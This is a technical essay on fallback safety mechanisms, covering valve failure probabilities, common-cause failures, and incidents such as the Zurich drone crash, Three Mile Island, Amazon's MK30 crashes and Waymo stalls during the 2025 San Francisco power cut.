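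Maintenance can also introduce faults, like the missing padlock at Buncefield. Hauge and colleagues found two valves that could not close because someone had mounted their solenoid valves wrongly during a modification. A test should therefore end with a check that the equipment is back in service.

### Average probability of failure on demand

The process industry measures idle safety equipment by its *average probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it fails to act if an emergency comes at a random moment. The measure suits functions that a plant needs at most once a year. A car's ordinary brakes work many times a day, so nearly every trip tests them, and engineers count their dangerous failures per hour instead. A backup brake circuit or a parachute is rarely used, like the valve, so PFD suits it better.

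Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between proof tests. If the rate is constant, the probability that the valve has failed *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is

PFD ≈ λT / 2.

For a valve with 0.000002 failures an hour and a yearly test, or 8,760 hours, this gives

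0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876.

The valve would fail in about 1 emergency in 114. This means the tank is unprotected for an average of 3.2 days a year, and nobody knows which days. Testing the valve twice a year would halve the unprotected time.

IEC 61508 sorts such results into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a factor of ten. SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 down to 0.001, and so on. The valve alone would just reach SIL 2, but the level applies to the whole function. Lundteigen uses example rates of 0.000001 an hour for a sensor and 0.0000001 for a controller. With one of each, tested yearly, the total is

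0.00438 + 0.00044 + 0.00876 ≈ 0.0136,

which is only SIL 1. The valve contributes nearly two thirds of the total and the controller about 3%.

### Partial-stroke tests

Closing a valve fully usually interrupts production, so operators are reluctant to do it often. In a partial-stroke test, the valve moves a short way, perhaps a tenth of its travel, and returns while liquid keeps flowing. The test shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it can close completely, in time and without leaking.

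Pepperl+Fuchs' *SIL Slam 2020* (2020), a set of conference slides, gives a formula for tests that find only some of the faults:

PFD = C₀λT₀ / 2 + (C₁ − C₀)λT₁ / 2 + (1 − C₁)λT₂ / 2.

For a valve, C₀ is the share of dangerous faults that a partial-stroke test finds, and T₀ is the interval between those tests. C₁ and T₁ are the same quantities for a full test. Faults that neither test finds remain until the operator replaces the valve after T₂ hours.

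Suppose that a monthly partial-stroke test finds 60% of faults, a yearly full test finds 90%, and the operator replaces the valve after ten years. These figures are invented. With the same failure rate as before, the PFD is

0.00044 + 0.00263 + 0.00876 ≈ 0.0118.

Without the monthly partial-stroke test, the PFD would rise to 0.0166. With the test, nearly three quarters of the PFD comes from the 10% of faults that no test finds, because they can last for years. If the yearly test found every fault, the PFD would fall to 0.0039. This operator would gain more from a better yearly test, perhaps with a leak check at full pressure, than from moving the valve every week.

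### Why a second valve may not help much

The operator could also fit a second identical valve in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently, the probability that both have failed *t* hours after a test is about (λ*t*)². The average of *t*² over the interval is T²/3, so

PFD ≈ (λT)² / 3 = 0.01752² / 3 ≈ 0.000102.

That is about 86 times better than one valve, but two identical valves on the same pipe are seldom independent. The same dirt, frost or badly written maintenance procedure can disable both, which engineers call a *common cause failure*. The usual model uses a factor β, the share of a device's failures that come from a shared cause, and assumes that such a cause disables every device in the group:

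PFD ≈ βλT / 2 + ((1 − β)λT)² / 3.

If β is 10%, the result is

0.000876 + 0.000083 ≈ 0.00096,

only about 9 times better than one valve. The shared failures now make up over 90% of the total. A third identical valve would reduce the PFD by less than a further 9%.

Field data suggest that a β of 10% is not pessimistic. Hauge and colleagues found 279 dangerous undetected failures among 1,120 shutdown valves, and 68 of them belonged to 12 shared events. In the largest of the events they describe, poorly designed hydraulic connections slowed 19 valves. In another, temperature changes altered the thickness of the hydraulic oil and slowed six. Different ways of estimating β gave 10%, 16% and 24%, and Hauge and colleagues settled on 12%, compared with the 5% in a 2013 handbook. Raising β from 5% to 12% in the two-valve example increases the PFD from 0.00053 to 0.00113.

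The estimates for individual installations ranged from 5% to 40%, so an average may be badly wrong for any one site. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the factors using much more data, and a new calculation should start from those.

To reduce β, an engineer has to identify why a single cause could affect both devices. Lundteigen calls these reasons coupling factors, such as an identical design, the same location or the same maintenance crew. A mechanical relief valve is a better backup for an electronic pressure shutdown than a second electronic system, because it has no sensors or software to share. On the tank, an overflow pipe to a spare tank would still work if both inlet valves stuck open.

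### Where safety systems fail

Field counts consistently show that few failures come from the logic, the part that runs the program. The largest share comes from sensors in some counts and from final elements, such as valves and their actuators, in others.

An often-cited split from IEC 61508 attributes 35% of a safety function's probability of failure on demand (PFD) to sensors, 15% to logic and 50% to final elements. *Sources of Mistakes in PFD Calculations for Safety-Related Loop Typicals* (Dupont, Litz and Netter) compares this split with data from up to 37 companies in NAMUR, a process-industry association for users of automation. In the data for 2004 and 2005, sensors contributed the most and logic about 10%. *3. SIL-Slam* (Knödler, Kindermann and colleagues, 2022) gives a later NAMUR count of 282 failures in sensors (52%), 13 in logic (2%) and 248 in actuators (46%), but does not define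 what the count includes. A speaker quoted in Automation World's *SIS in Field Instrumentation* put final elements at 50%, sensors at 42% and logic at 8%.

A team that has verified only its software has therefore covered a small part of the risk.

The failure rates vary far more than these shares. Hauge and colleagues' 279 valve failures occurred in 25.2 million hours of operation, or about 0.000011 an hour. Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz (2022) derived a rate below 0.0000001 an hour for valves and their attachments in chemical plants, over 100 times lower, in *Random Failures of Mechanical Components in Safety Instrumented Systems*. With a yearly test, the PFD would be about 0.05 at the higher rate, which corresponds to SIL 1, and 0.0004 at the lower one, which corresponds to SIL 3.

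Harsher conditions on oil and gas installations probably explain part of the gap. But Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz also counted only random failures, whereas Hauge and colleagues included mistakes in design and maintenance. Anyone reading a PFD in a safety document should ask where the failure rate came from and which failures it includes.

### The Zurich drone crash

On 9 May 2019, a delivery drone fell into a wood in Zurich after its emergency parachute came off. The American company Matternet had built the drone and was operating it for Swiss Post to carry laboratory samples between hospitals and the university. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) examined the wreck and the flight log. The STSB's *Final Report No. 2390* shows that the software triggered the fallback as designed and that the equipment then failed.

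About 50 seconds after take-off, vibrations began to disturb the drone's motion sensors. Their cause is unknown but may have been a bird strike or an already damaged propeller. The drone had three sensor units, but its software could compare only two, so it could not tell which was wrong. Twenty-two seconds later, the difference between their readings passed a limit, and the flight termination system took over.

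The system melted a wire that held the parachute in its container, the parachute shot out, and the motors stopped. But the parachute cord ran over a sharp edge on the drone's frame, and the jolt of the parachute opening cut the cord. The drone fell from about 100 metres and hit the ground near a group of playing children. Two teachers saw the crash from about 50 metres away. The crash injured nobody, but neither the teachers nor the children had heard the warning siren.

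In January, a nearly identical drone had come down on Lake Zurich under its parachute after a short circuit cut the power to its satellite positioning. IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019) reports that the safety mechanisms worked flawlessly that time, and that the drones were then given a redundant power circuit. The new circuit addressed the shared power supply but not the frame. IEEE Spectrum's *Swiss Post Suspends Drone Delivery Service After Second Crash* reports about 3,000 successful flights before the January crash. Those flights provide almost no evidence about the parachute, because a drone that lands normally never opens it.

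Even with an intact cord, the drone could have injured someone. According to Matternet, it descended under its parachute at 3 to 5 metres a second. At 5 m/s and its maximum weight of 13.2 kg, its energy on impact would be

½ × 13.2 × 5² = 165 joules.

STSB calculated 118 joules for the empty drone, above the traditional limit of 80 joules for fatal injury. American rules from 2021 set limits of about 15 and 34 joules for flights over people, depending on the type of operation. Those limits apply to the energy a rigid object would transfer to a person, so they can't be compared directly with the drone's total energy. As a rough guide, reducing 118 joules to 34 would take a parachute with about 3.5 times the area, because the energy in a steady descent is inversely proportional to the parachute's area.

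### What changed, and the parachute standard

Matternet removed the sharp edges, covered the contact areas with stainless steel and added a second cord. It also fitted a louder, continuous siren and reduced the drone's maximum speed from 20 to 16 m/s. The software now compares two sensor units that both have vibration damping. This should prevent some false alarms, but if the two units disagree, the comparison still can't show which is wrong.

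A second cord protects less than it appears to if both cords run over the same edge, so removing the edge was probably the more important change.

A parachute standard that covered this defect already existed. ASTM F3322, which the American standards body ASTM published in September 2018, requires that:

- burrs and sharp edges do not catch, damage or cut the lines as the parachute opens
- the parachute and its lines have protection from abrasion and do not tangle
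- the drone descends at the specified rate
- a manual trigger supplements the automatic one
- warning labels alert rescuers.

The standard sets no limit on impact energy and leaves that to the aviation authorities, most of which had no limit when the standard was published. A parachute can therefore comply with the standard and still bring a drone down too hard.

After the crash, the Swiss aviation office required Matternet's parachute to comply with F3322 and its maintenance instructions to include repeated inspections. When flights resumed, the approval used SORA, an international method for assessing the risk of drone operations. A parachute could count at SORA's highest level of robustness only if a competent third party validated it. Matternet's evidence was compliance with the 2018 edition of F3322, demonstration flights and a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Swiss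 office was still using SORA version 2.0 in May 2023.

STSB also wanted drones to need their parachutes less often. The drone in January had still been flying stably and might have been able to land under power, so STSB recommended that such drones attempt a controlled end to the flight before releasing the parachute.

STSB also recommended spare motors. A drone with four motors crashes or needs its parachute if any one fails, but one with six can survive some double failures. For motors that each fail once every 1,600 hours, STSB calculated that propulsion fails about once in 400 hours with four motors and once in 85,333 with six. These figures assume that motors fail independently. If 10% of failures came from a shared cause that stopped all six motors, such as a dead battery or ice, a six-motor drone would lose propulsion about once in 14,000 hours. That is still much better than with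 four motors, but the drone would need a parachute with its own power supply.

### Working equipment in unexpected conditions

A failure rate covers equipment that wears out or breaks at random, but not equipment that works as designed and is wrong for the job. Lundteigen's example is a working smoke detector in a place that smoke never reaches. The standards call these failures *systematic* because they recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design or procedure. Eleven of the valves that Hauge and colleagues studied could not do their job because they were built to open on failure but had been installed where they had to close. More frequent tests could reveal such a mistake sooner, but replacing the valves with new ones of the same type would not help.

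These failures are common. In *Process automation now more important than ever*, Process Worldwide's account of NAMUR's 2021 meeting, Hablawetz says that errors in handling devices outnumber faults in the devices themselves. Bennerscheid and Kleinert (2025), in *Alternative Ansätze zur Betriebsbewährtheit*, cite German inspection reports for 2022 that list many defects in the design, documentation and classification of chemical plants' safety equipment.

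Engineers disagree about whether to include systematic failures in the PFD. Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz exclude them because they don't occur at a steady rate, and argue that users should concentrate on eliminating them. Lundteigen notes that companies usually include them because they seldom remove the cause completely. The boundary between systematic and random failures is also uncertain. Lundteigen lists corrosion as a random failure, but Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz treat it as systematic, so a rusty valve can raise the PFD under Lundteigen's classification but not under theirs.

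For someone approving a fallback, it is safer to count every failure from the field until there is evidence that its cause is gone. But even this figure reflects only conditions that have already occurred. Suppose the tank's supplier installs a stronger pump, and the motor can no longer close the inlet valve against the higher pressure. The valve has no fault and its calculated PFD is still 0.00876, but it will fail to close whenever the new pump runs at full pressure.

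The best defence is to record the conditions in which someone has seen the handler work and compare them with those in which it may have to act. For the valve, these include pressure, temperature and the type of liquid. For the parachute, they include speed, height, weight and whether the drone is tumbling. If an emergency could fall outside the tested range, the operator can extend the tests or restrict the operation, as Matternet did by lowering its speed limit. The operator should likewise retest the valve at the higher pressure of the supplier's new pump before the first delivery.

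## Confirming that the intended result occurred

Failure rates and proof tests show how likely a valve is to close on command, but finding out whether it has closed this time requires an outcome check. The check's designer has to choose a quantity that differs between success and failure, a way to measure it independently of the command, a deadline, and a response to each possible result.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

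On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open.

During the Three Mile Island accident, a light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding a valve open had gone off, and the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only the signal to close, not the valve's position. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, and the light helped to hide the same failure during the accident.

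Water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and feared that the system was overfilling. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was then uncovered for long periods, and the Commission estimated that the cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not reduced the flow.

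Other readings could have revealed the open valve, but the operators had an explanation or a separate response for each one.

| Reading | What it could have shown | What the operators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| The valve's drain pipe reached 285°F (141°C). | One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. | The pipe often read close to 200°F because of a small leak, and they put the rest down to leftover heat. |
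| Pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose. | The system was losing water, and steam was pushing what remained into the pressurizer. | They took the high level to mean that there was plenty of water. |
| Water collected in the sump of the reactor building. | A pipe or valve was leaking. | They did not know its source and stopped the sump pumps. |
| The reactor building grew hotter and its pressure rose. | Steam was escaping into it. | They turned on cooling equipment and fans. |

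More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to separate the important ones from the rest. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

The leak ended when the operators shut the block valve, a backup valve in the same line, and the pressure then began to rise. Closing the block valve in the first few minutes would therefore have been a good way to check for the leak as well as stop it. At Davis-Besse, a similar plant where a relief valve stuck open in 1977, operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

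### What later rules required

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's action plan called for control rooms to show the positions of relief and safety valves. The NRC applied this requirement to every operating plant and every applicant for an operating licence. Plants could measure a valve's position directly or detect flow in the pipe beyond it.

Engineers also tested microphone-like sensors that pick up the noise of escaping steam. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, explains that these sensors attach to the outside of the valve or to nearby piping, so they don't rely on the circuit that sends the command. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reported that, in tests on six types of valve, the noise was 100 to 1,000 times greater when the valve was open than when it was shut. Drain-pipe temperature was a much poorer indicator, because a slightly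 leaky valve already brought the pipe close to the 200°F limit.

By 1995, the first unit at Beaver Valley, another Pennsylvania plant, had several kinds of evidence about each relief valve. *Accident Monitoring Instrumentation* (1995), a request to change the plant's licence, lists a switch on the valve stem, acoustic detectors, a temperature sensor on the discharge pipe, and readings from the tank that collects the discharge. The switch shows the stem's position, while the other instruments show whether anything is flowing through the valve. Operators need both kinds of evidence because a damaged seat could let steam through even when the stem is in the closed position.

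### How much a "closed" reading is worth

Suppose a valve fails to close 1% of the time, and a panel light shows "closed" whenever the close command is sent, whether or not the valve has moved. After the operator looks at the light, the chance that the valve is open is still 1%.

Now suppose that the plant fits a position sensor. It reads "closed" for 99% of closed valves, but also for 5% of open ones. In 10,000 attempts to close the valve, the average results are:

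| | Sensor reads "closed" | Sensor reads "open" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve is closed | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Valve is open | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Of the 9,806 "closed" readings, 5 are wrong. The chance that the valve is open after such a reading is

5 / 9,806 ≈ 0.05%,

about 20 times lower than with the light. An "open" reading is much less reliable, since 99 of the 194 are false alarms. Even a good sensor produces many false alarms when the failure it looks for is rare.

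The difference between 1% and 0.05% can change what the operator should do. Suppose that closing a second valve costs $1,000 in lost production, and that leaving the first one open causes $1 million of damage. If the second valve always works, closing it is worthwhile when the chance that the first is open exceeds 0.1%. An operator who has only the light should therefore close the second valve every time. An operator who also has the sensor needs to close it only when the sensor reads "open".

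The 5% figure must be based on how valves actually fail. If the sensor measures the motor's position and the usual fault is a broken stem, the sensor may read "closed" for nearly every open valve, which would make it little better than the light.

### An outcome check for the storage tank

The storage tank from the first section shows how to set a deadline. Its rim is at 400 cm, its level switch is at 380 cm, and the level rises by at most 0.5 cm a second. The inlet valve may not close until 22 seconds after liquid reaches the switch. Suppose the operator adds a second valve further up the pipe, which also takes 20 seconds to close, plus 1 second for its command.

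If the first valve never moves, liquid can reach the rim after 40 seconds. The controller must therefore send the second command by 19 seconds. A working first valve may still be closing then, so the controller can't wait to confirm that the valve has closed.

Lowering the switch to 370 cm solves this. Liquid now needs at least 60 seconds to reach the rim, and the second valve takes 21 seconds to close, so the second command can wait until 39 seconds. A separate level gauge, accurate to 0.5 cm, takes readings at 22 and 32 seconds. At full flow the level rises by 5 cm between them. With the valve shut, measurement error can make the readings differ by up to 1 cm, so a larger rise means that liquid is still coming in. If the second valve starts closing at 32 seconds, the level stops at or below 396.5 cm.

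A valve that is nearly shut needs a longer test. If it lets through a tenth of the full flow, the level rises by only 0.5 cm in ten seconds, too little for the gauge to detect. After a minute the level has risen 3 cm, which is enough. The controller should take a third reading at 82 seconds. Any leak that could pass the first comparison raises the level by at most 0.2 cm a second, which leaves enough time to close the second valve after the third reading.

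Two situations could still produce a false confirmation. If someone is emptying the tank as fast as it fills, the level stays steady with the inlet open. A flow meter on the inlet would detect this, though it would miss liquid from another pipe. The gauge might also be stuck, like the one at Buncefield, and a stuck gauge gives the steady reading that passes the check. The controller can guard against this by accepting a steady reading only if the gauge showed the level rising before the close command.

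### Confirmed, contradicted and unknown

The check has three possible answers, and the designer has to decide in advance what the controller will do about each.

| Answer | Evidence from the tank | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The gauge was rising before the command, then changed by no more than 1 cm between 22 and 32 seconds. | Keep the inlet shut and take the third reading. |
| Contradicted | The gauge rose by more than 1 cm. | Close the second valve and tell the supplier to stop pumping. |
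| Unknown | The reading is missing or late, or the gauge was not moving before the command. | Close the second valve and send someone to look. |

Programmers can easily write code that accidentally treats "unknown" as "confirmed". A program that raises an alarm only when it receives a bad reading will raise none if the sensor's cable breaks, and every later check will seem to pass. The same problem occurs when software calls an outside service and gets no reply.

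A missing reading can also be evidence of failure. In another invented example, the valve again fails to close 1% of the time. The sensor gives no reading in 0.5% of successful closures but in half of the failures, because a power cut often disables the valve and the sensor together. When no reading arrives, the chance that the valve is open is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 50%.

A controller that counted silence as success would be wrong half the time in those cases.

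An unknown result doesn't always call for an immediate emergency response. The Beaver Valley nuclear plant's licence set deadlines for restoring its accident-monitoring instruments. If too few of a required type were working, the operators had 48 hours to repair them and then 12 hours to reach hot shutdown. If the minimum number were working but not the full set, they had seven days for repairs, then the same 12 hours to shut down. Those limits suit a plant in normal operation that has lost an instrument it may need later, but they would be far too long for a tank that may already be overfilling.

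### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, because their software falsely confirmed that they had landed. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based partly on investigation documents, describes the crashes. The first drone had dropped a package and returned to its landing pad when its lidar, which measures height by bouncing laser light off the ground, gave a faulty reading. The software registered a landing and switched off all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet.

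The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, attributed the loss of power to an altitude error from a recent software update. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* repeats that finding for one of the crashes and records no injuries. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the investigators told the New York Post the drones had wrongly detected a landing.

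The role of the weather is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in it. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that, according to the final investigation report, there was no rain in the area that day. This matters for testing the repair, because tests in dry weather could miss the fault if rain triggered it.

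Switching off the propellers is right for a drone on the ground, where spinning blades can injure people. At 66 metres, it makes the drone fall for about 3.7 seconds and hit the ground at about 130 km/h, ignoring air resistance. The landing check was as critical as the motors, because a single wrong result from it removed all lift.

The previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that pressed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the drone counted as landed only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. It also said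 it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

If Bloomberg's description of the vote is right, a false lidar reading could not have shut down an MK27 in the air while both switches worked. The critics therefore have the better argument about this error. Amazon is right that switches can also fail, since mud or ice could jam both switches, which would then outvote a correct lidar. A second lidar running the same software probably would not have helped much, because two drones made the same error within four minutes.

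Amazon says that it now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it declined to explain how. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025. While flights were paused, Amazon wrote that dust could also, in extremely rare cases, make the drone misread its position relative to the ground, though this had never caused a safety issue. It had made 5,166 test flights by then. Even that many flights without a false landing signal would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,700. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that the company's drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day. At that volume, a rate of 1 in 1,700 would mean more than three false signals a day.

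A drone could check whether it has landed without relying on its height sensor. For example, it could cut its thrust to 90% of what it needs to hover and read its accelerometer. On the ground, the accelerometer would still show 1 g, because the ground supports the rest of the weight. In still air it would show about 0.9 g, and the drone would sink only 12 cm in the half second before the software restored full thrust. Wind and vibration would make the reading noisier, so engineers would have to test the method in bad weather too. If the result was unclear, the drone should keep its motors running.

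A drone that lands as a fallback must also check that the ground below is clear. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test of the MK30 drone's fallback landing, which Amazon calls Safe Contingent Land. Staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The flight ended in a collision with the ground or an object and caused substantial damage. A touchdown check could not have prevented the collision because it produces a result only after the drone has come down.

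### When a second action is worse than waiting

Outcome checks have drawbacks even when their sensors work. At Beaver Valley, the licence required both the main and backup indicators to work, so a broken backup could force a shutdown while the main indicator still worked. The operators asked to drop the requirement for the relief valves' acoustic detectors, arguing that it was unnecessarily restrictive. Dropping it would reduce needless shutdowns, but without the detectors the plant would rely more on the stem switch and on slower signs of a leak.

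The instruments can also deteriorate. The Supply System, a nuclear utility, warned that radiation and repeated heating could alter a valve's position-indicating system over time. It recommended regular checks, functional tests and calibration.

A monitor can also intervene too early. The humanoid robot at Siemens needed up to about 1.1 seconds to come to a balanced stop. If a monitor cut power after 0.5 seconds because the robot was still moving, the robot would fall even though the stop was working. The deadline should therefore be longer than the slowest acceptable stop. If people could be hurt before then, the robot needs a faster fallback or more space around it.

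Repeating the command is often harmless. A closed valve stays closed if it receives another "close" command, but if the same command alternately opens and closes the valve, repeating it reopens the valve. Repeating a command over a broken cable uses up time that may be needed to close another valve. Some actions can't be repeated, such as releasing a drone's only parachute.

If the second action could cause harm, another reading may be worth the delay. In the earlier valve example, an "open" reading left a 49% chance that the valve was open. Suppose a second sensor is equally accurate and errs independently of the first. If it also reads "open", the chance rises to about 99%. If it reads "closed", the chance falls to about 5%. The operator can then avoid most needless shutdowns, as long as the second reading arrives in time to act on it.

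For the tank, that limit is 39 seconds after liquid reaches the lowered switch. If the second sensor has not responded by then, the controller should close the second valve, because a late delivery does much less harm than an overflow. By contrast, a drone that cannot confirm it has landed should leave its motors on, but only for a limited time, because its battery will run out. Its designers therefore have to reserve enough charge for the drone to test for touchdown again, and to land properly if it is still in the air.

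## When people have to complete the fallback

When the tank's controller could not detect whether its valve had closed, the planned response included sending someone to look. Many fallbacks end with a request to a person. A driverless car that has stopped in traffic may need a remote operator, a recovery crew or the fire service, and it stays where it is until one of them acts. These people are part of the handler, just as a valve or a brake is, so whoever approves the fallback has to check them too.

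| What to verify | Useful evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The request reaches someone. | Answer times at night, and with one phone network down | The car does not recognise that it needs help. |
| That person understands the scene. | Trials in which operators find the hazard using only what the car sends | The blocked camera that stopped the car also supplies the operator's view. |
| That person has the means to act. | Trials in which operators move the car or keep it still, and crews tow it | The car's software rejects the operator's instruction. |
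| There are enough people. | The number of requests that staff can handle in the worst hour | Hundreds of cars ask at once. |

Remote operators help in two main ways. In remote assistance, the operator gives advice or approval while the car's software drives. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about their remote assistants and found that these workers generally guide the cars without driving them. The companies refused to tell him how often the assistants step in.

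### Stay, rejoin or limp

A remote operator who answers a stopped car has to decide whether it should stay put, rejoin the traffic or "limp" to a better place. Kröger and Brettin show how much the decision depends on why the car stopped. They sort nearly 30 reasons for stopping into three groups: failures during normal operation, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or sudden ice; reaching the limits of the conditions the car was designed for; and events the designers did not consider, such as unexpected behaviour by passengers. A car stopped by heavy rain may be able to continue when the rain ends, but one with a failing power supply could end up somewhere worse after even a short move.

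On a motorway, the operator has a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a traffic lane. But the connection may drop halfway to the shoulder, or the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane. There is usually less to gain from moving a car that is already on the shoulder. Even if it works again, the operator may leave it there because merging into fast traffic is riskier than waiting. On city streets, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles, so the operator often has more time. Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk, and Kröger and Brettin warn that the choice could then raise legal problems.

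To explore these decisions, they drew "scenario trees" for five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. A tree starts with one cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at each yes-or-no question until it reaches an end state. A question might be whether a backup supply works, whether the operator has a connection, or whether the car can still steer. Ten such questions can produce 1,024 end states, so the participants had to make assumptions to keep the trees manageable.

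In most of the cases, the car could stop by itself and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its design conditions, which raises the question of whether someone should monitor such cars continuously. Many paths ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with part of its driving system still broken. The branches have no probabilities, so designers can use the trees to find overlooked decisions but not to tell which ones operators will face most often.

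Existing rules give operators little help with these decisions. European Union rules leave the procedure after a stop to the manufacturer's operating manual. According to Kröger and Brettin, German and Swiss rules go further and require the operator to check the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic. In Germany, the operator must also suggest another manoeuvre if the car requests one, which the car carries out if its software accepts it. In Switzerland, if the software can't move the car, only a driver on site may do so. None of these rules includes instructions for handling a partial failure, such as the loss of a backup power supply, or for removing a car whose fault persists.

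The operator's job is also hard, because long quiet periods are broken by sudden demands, possibly from several cars at once, and most of the information comes from the car that has just failed. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. An engineer should therefore test operators with incomplete and misleading data, because clear video from a working car would make the task look easier than it is.

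### Where remote driving should be allowed

A remote operator can lose the connection at any moment. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens if this occurs in a construction zone. The car's software can't drive through the zone by itself, so it calls an operator, who guides it between the cones. If the connection fails halfway through, the software has to bring the car to a safe stop in surroundings it was not designed to handle.

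One simple answer is to brake in a straight line. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated this on a city street with a human driver following, using various braking rates and reaction times. They found a high probability of a rear-end collision, even when the car braked no harder than a human would.

An invented example shows why. Two cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), 15 metres apart. The front car loses its connection and brakes at 4 m/s². The driver behind starts braking at the same rate 1.5 seconds later, when the gap is 10.5 metres and the car behind is 6 m/s faster. It closes the gap in 1.75 seconds and hits the front car at a relative speed of about 22 km/h. If both cars brake at 2 m/s², the impact is half as fast, but the front car needs 48 metres to stop instead of 24, so in a construction zone it might hit a worker before stopping.

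Brettin and colleagues propose that a company should allow remote operation only where the car can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition after losing its connection. A dedicated onboard system would carry out this stop. It would need to be able to stop safely in the construction zone, but would not need to drive all the way through it. This limit would apply to both remote driving and remote assistance.

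Companies currently choose where to operate remotely mainly by measuring network quality. Good coverage reduces lost connections, but no company controls every phone mast, and even a very reliable network can fail at the wrong moment. Under the proposal, a lost connection would still interrupt the trip but should no longer put anyone in danger. The drawback is that remote operators would be unable to drive a car through some of the places its software can't handle. Brettin and colleagues would consider exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing a passenger from immediate danger.

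The proposal is an argument with a worked example, and nobody has yet shown that such a stopping system would work in real construction zones. It does give an approver a clear test, which is to cut the connection at each difficult point on a route and see where the car stops. If the car can't stop acceptably at one of those points, the operator should not guide it there.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

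On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

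The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during a power cut. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car by hand, and first responders removed at least two cars themselves. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

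Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many of them sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

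The 7,000 crossings show that the software could often handle a dark signal, but about 1,500 cars stalled. If every stall happened at a dark signal, about 18% of 8,500 attempts ended with a car stuck. The true share is probably lower, because some cars will have been stuck behind others.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers several other explanations. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected their operators' recommendations. He also suspects poor management of the queue, a problem he has seen elsewhere in the industry, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Operators may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo's account supports the overloaded queue as at least part of the cause.

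A stalled car with its hazard lights on has not reached a safe state if an ambulance is waiting behind it, even though the car is stopped and stable and could appear to have completed its fallback. According to Smith, a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

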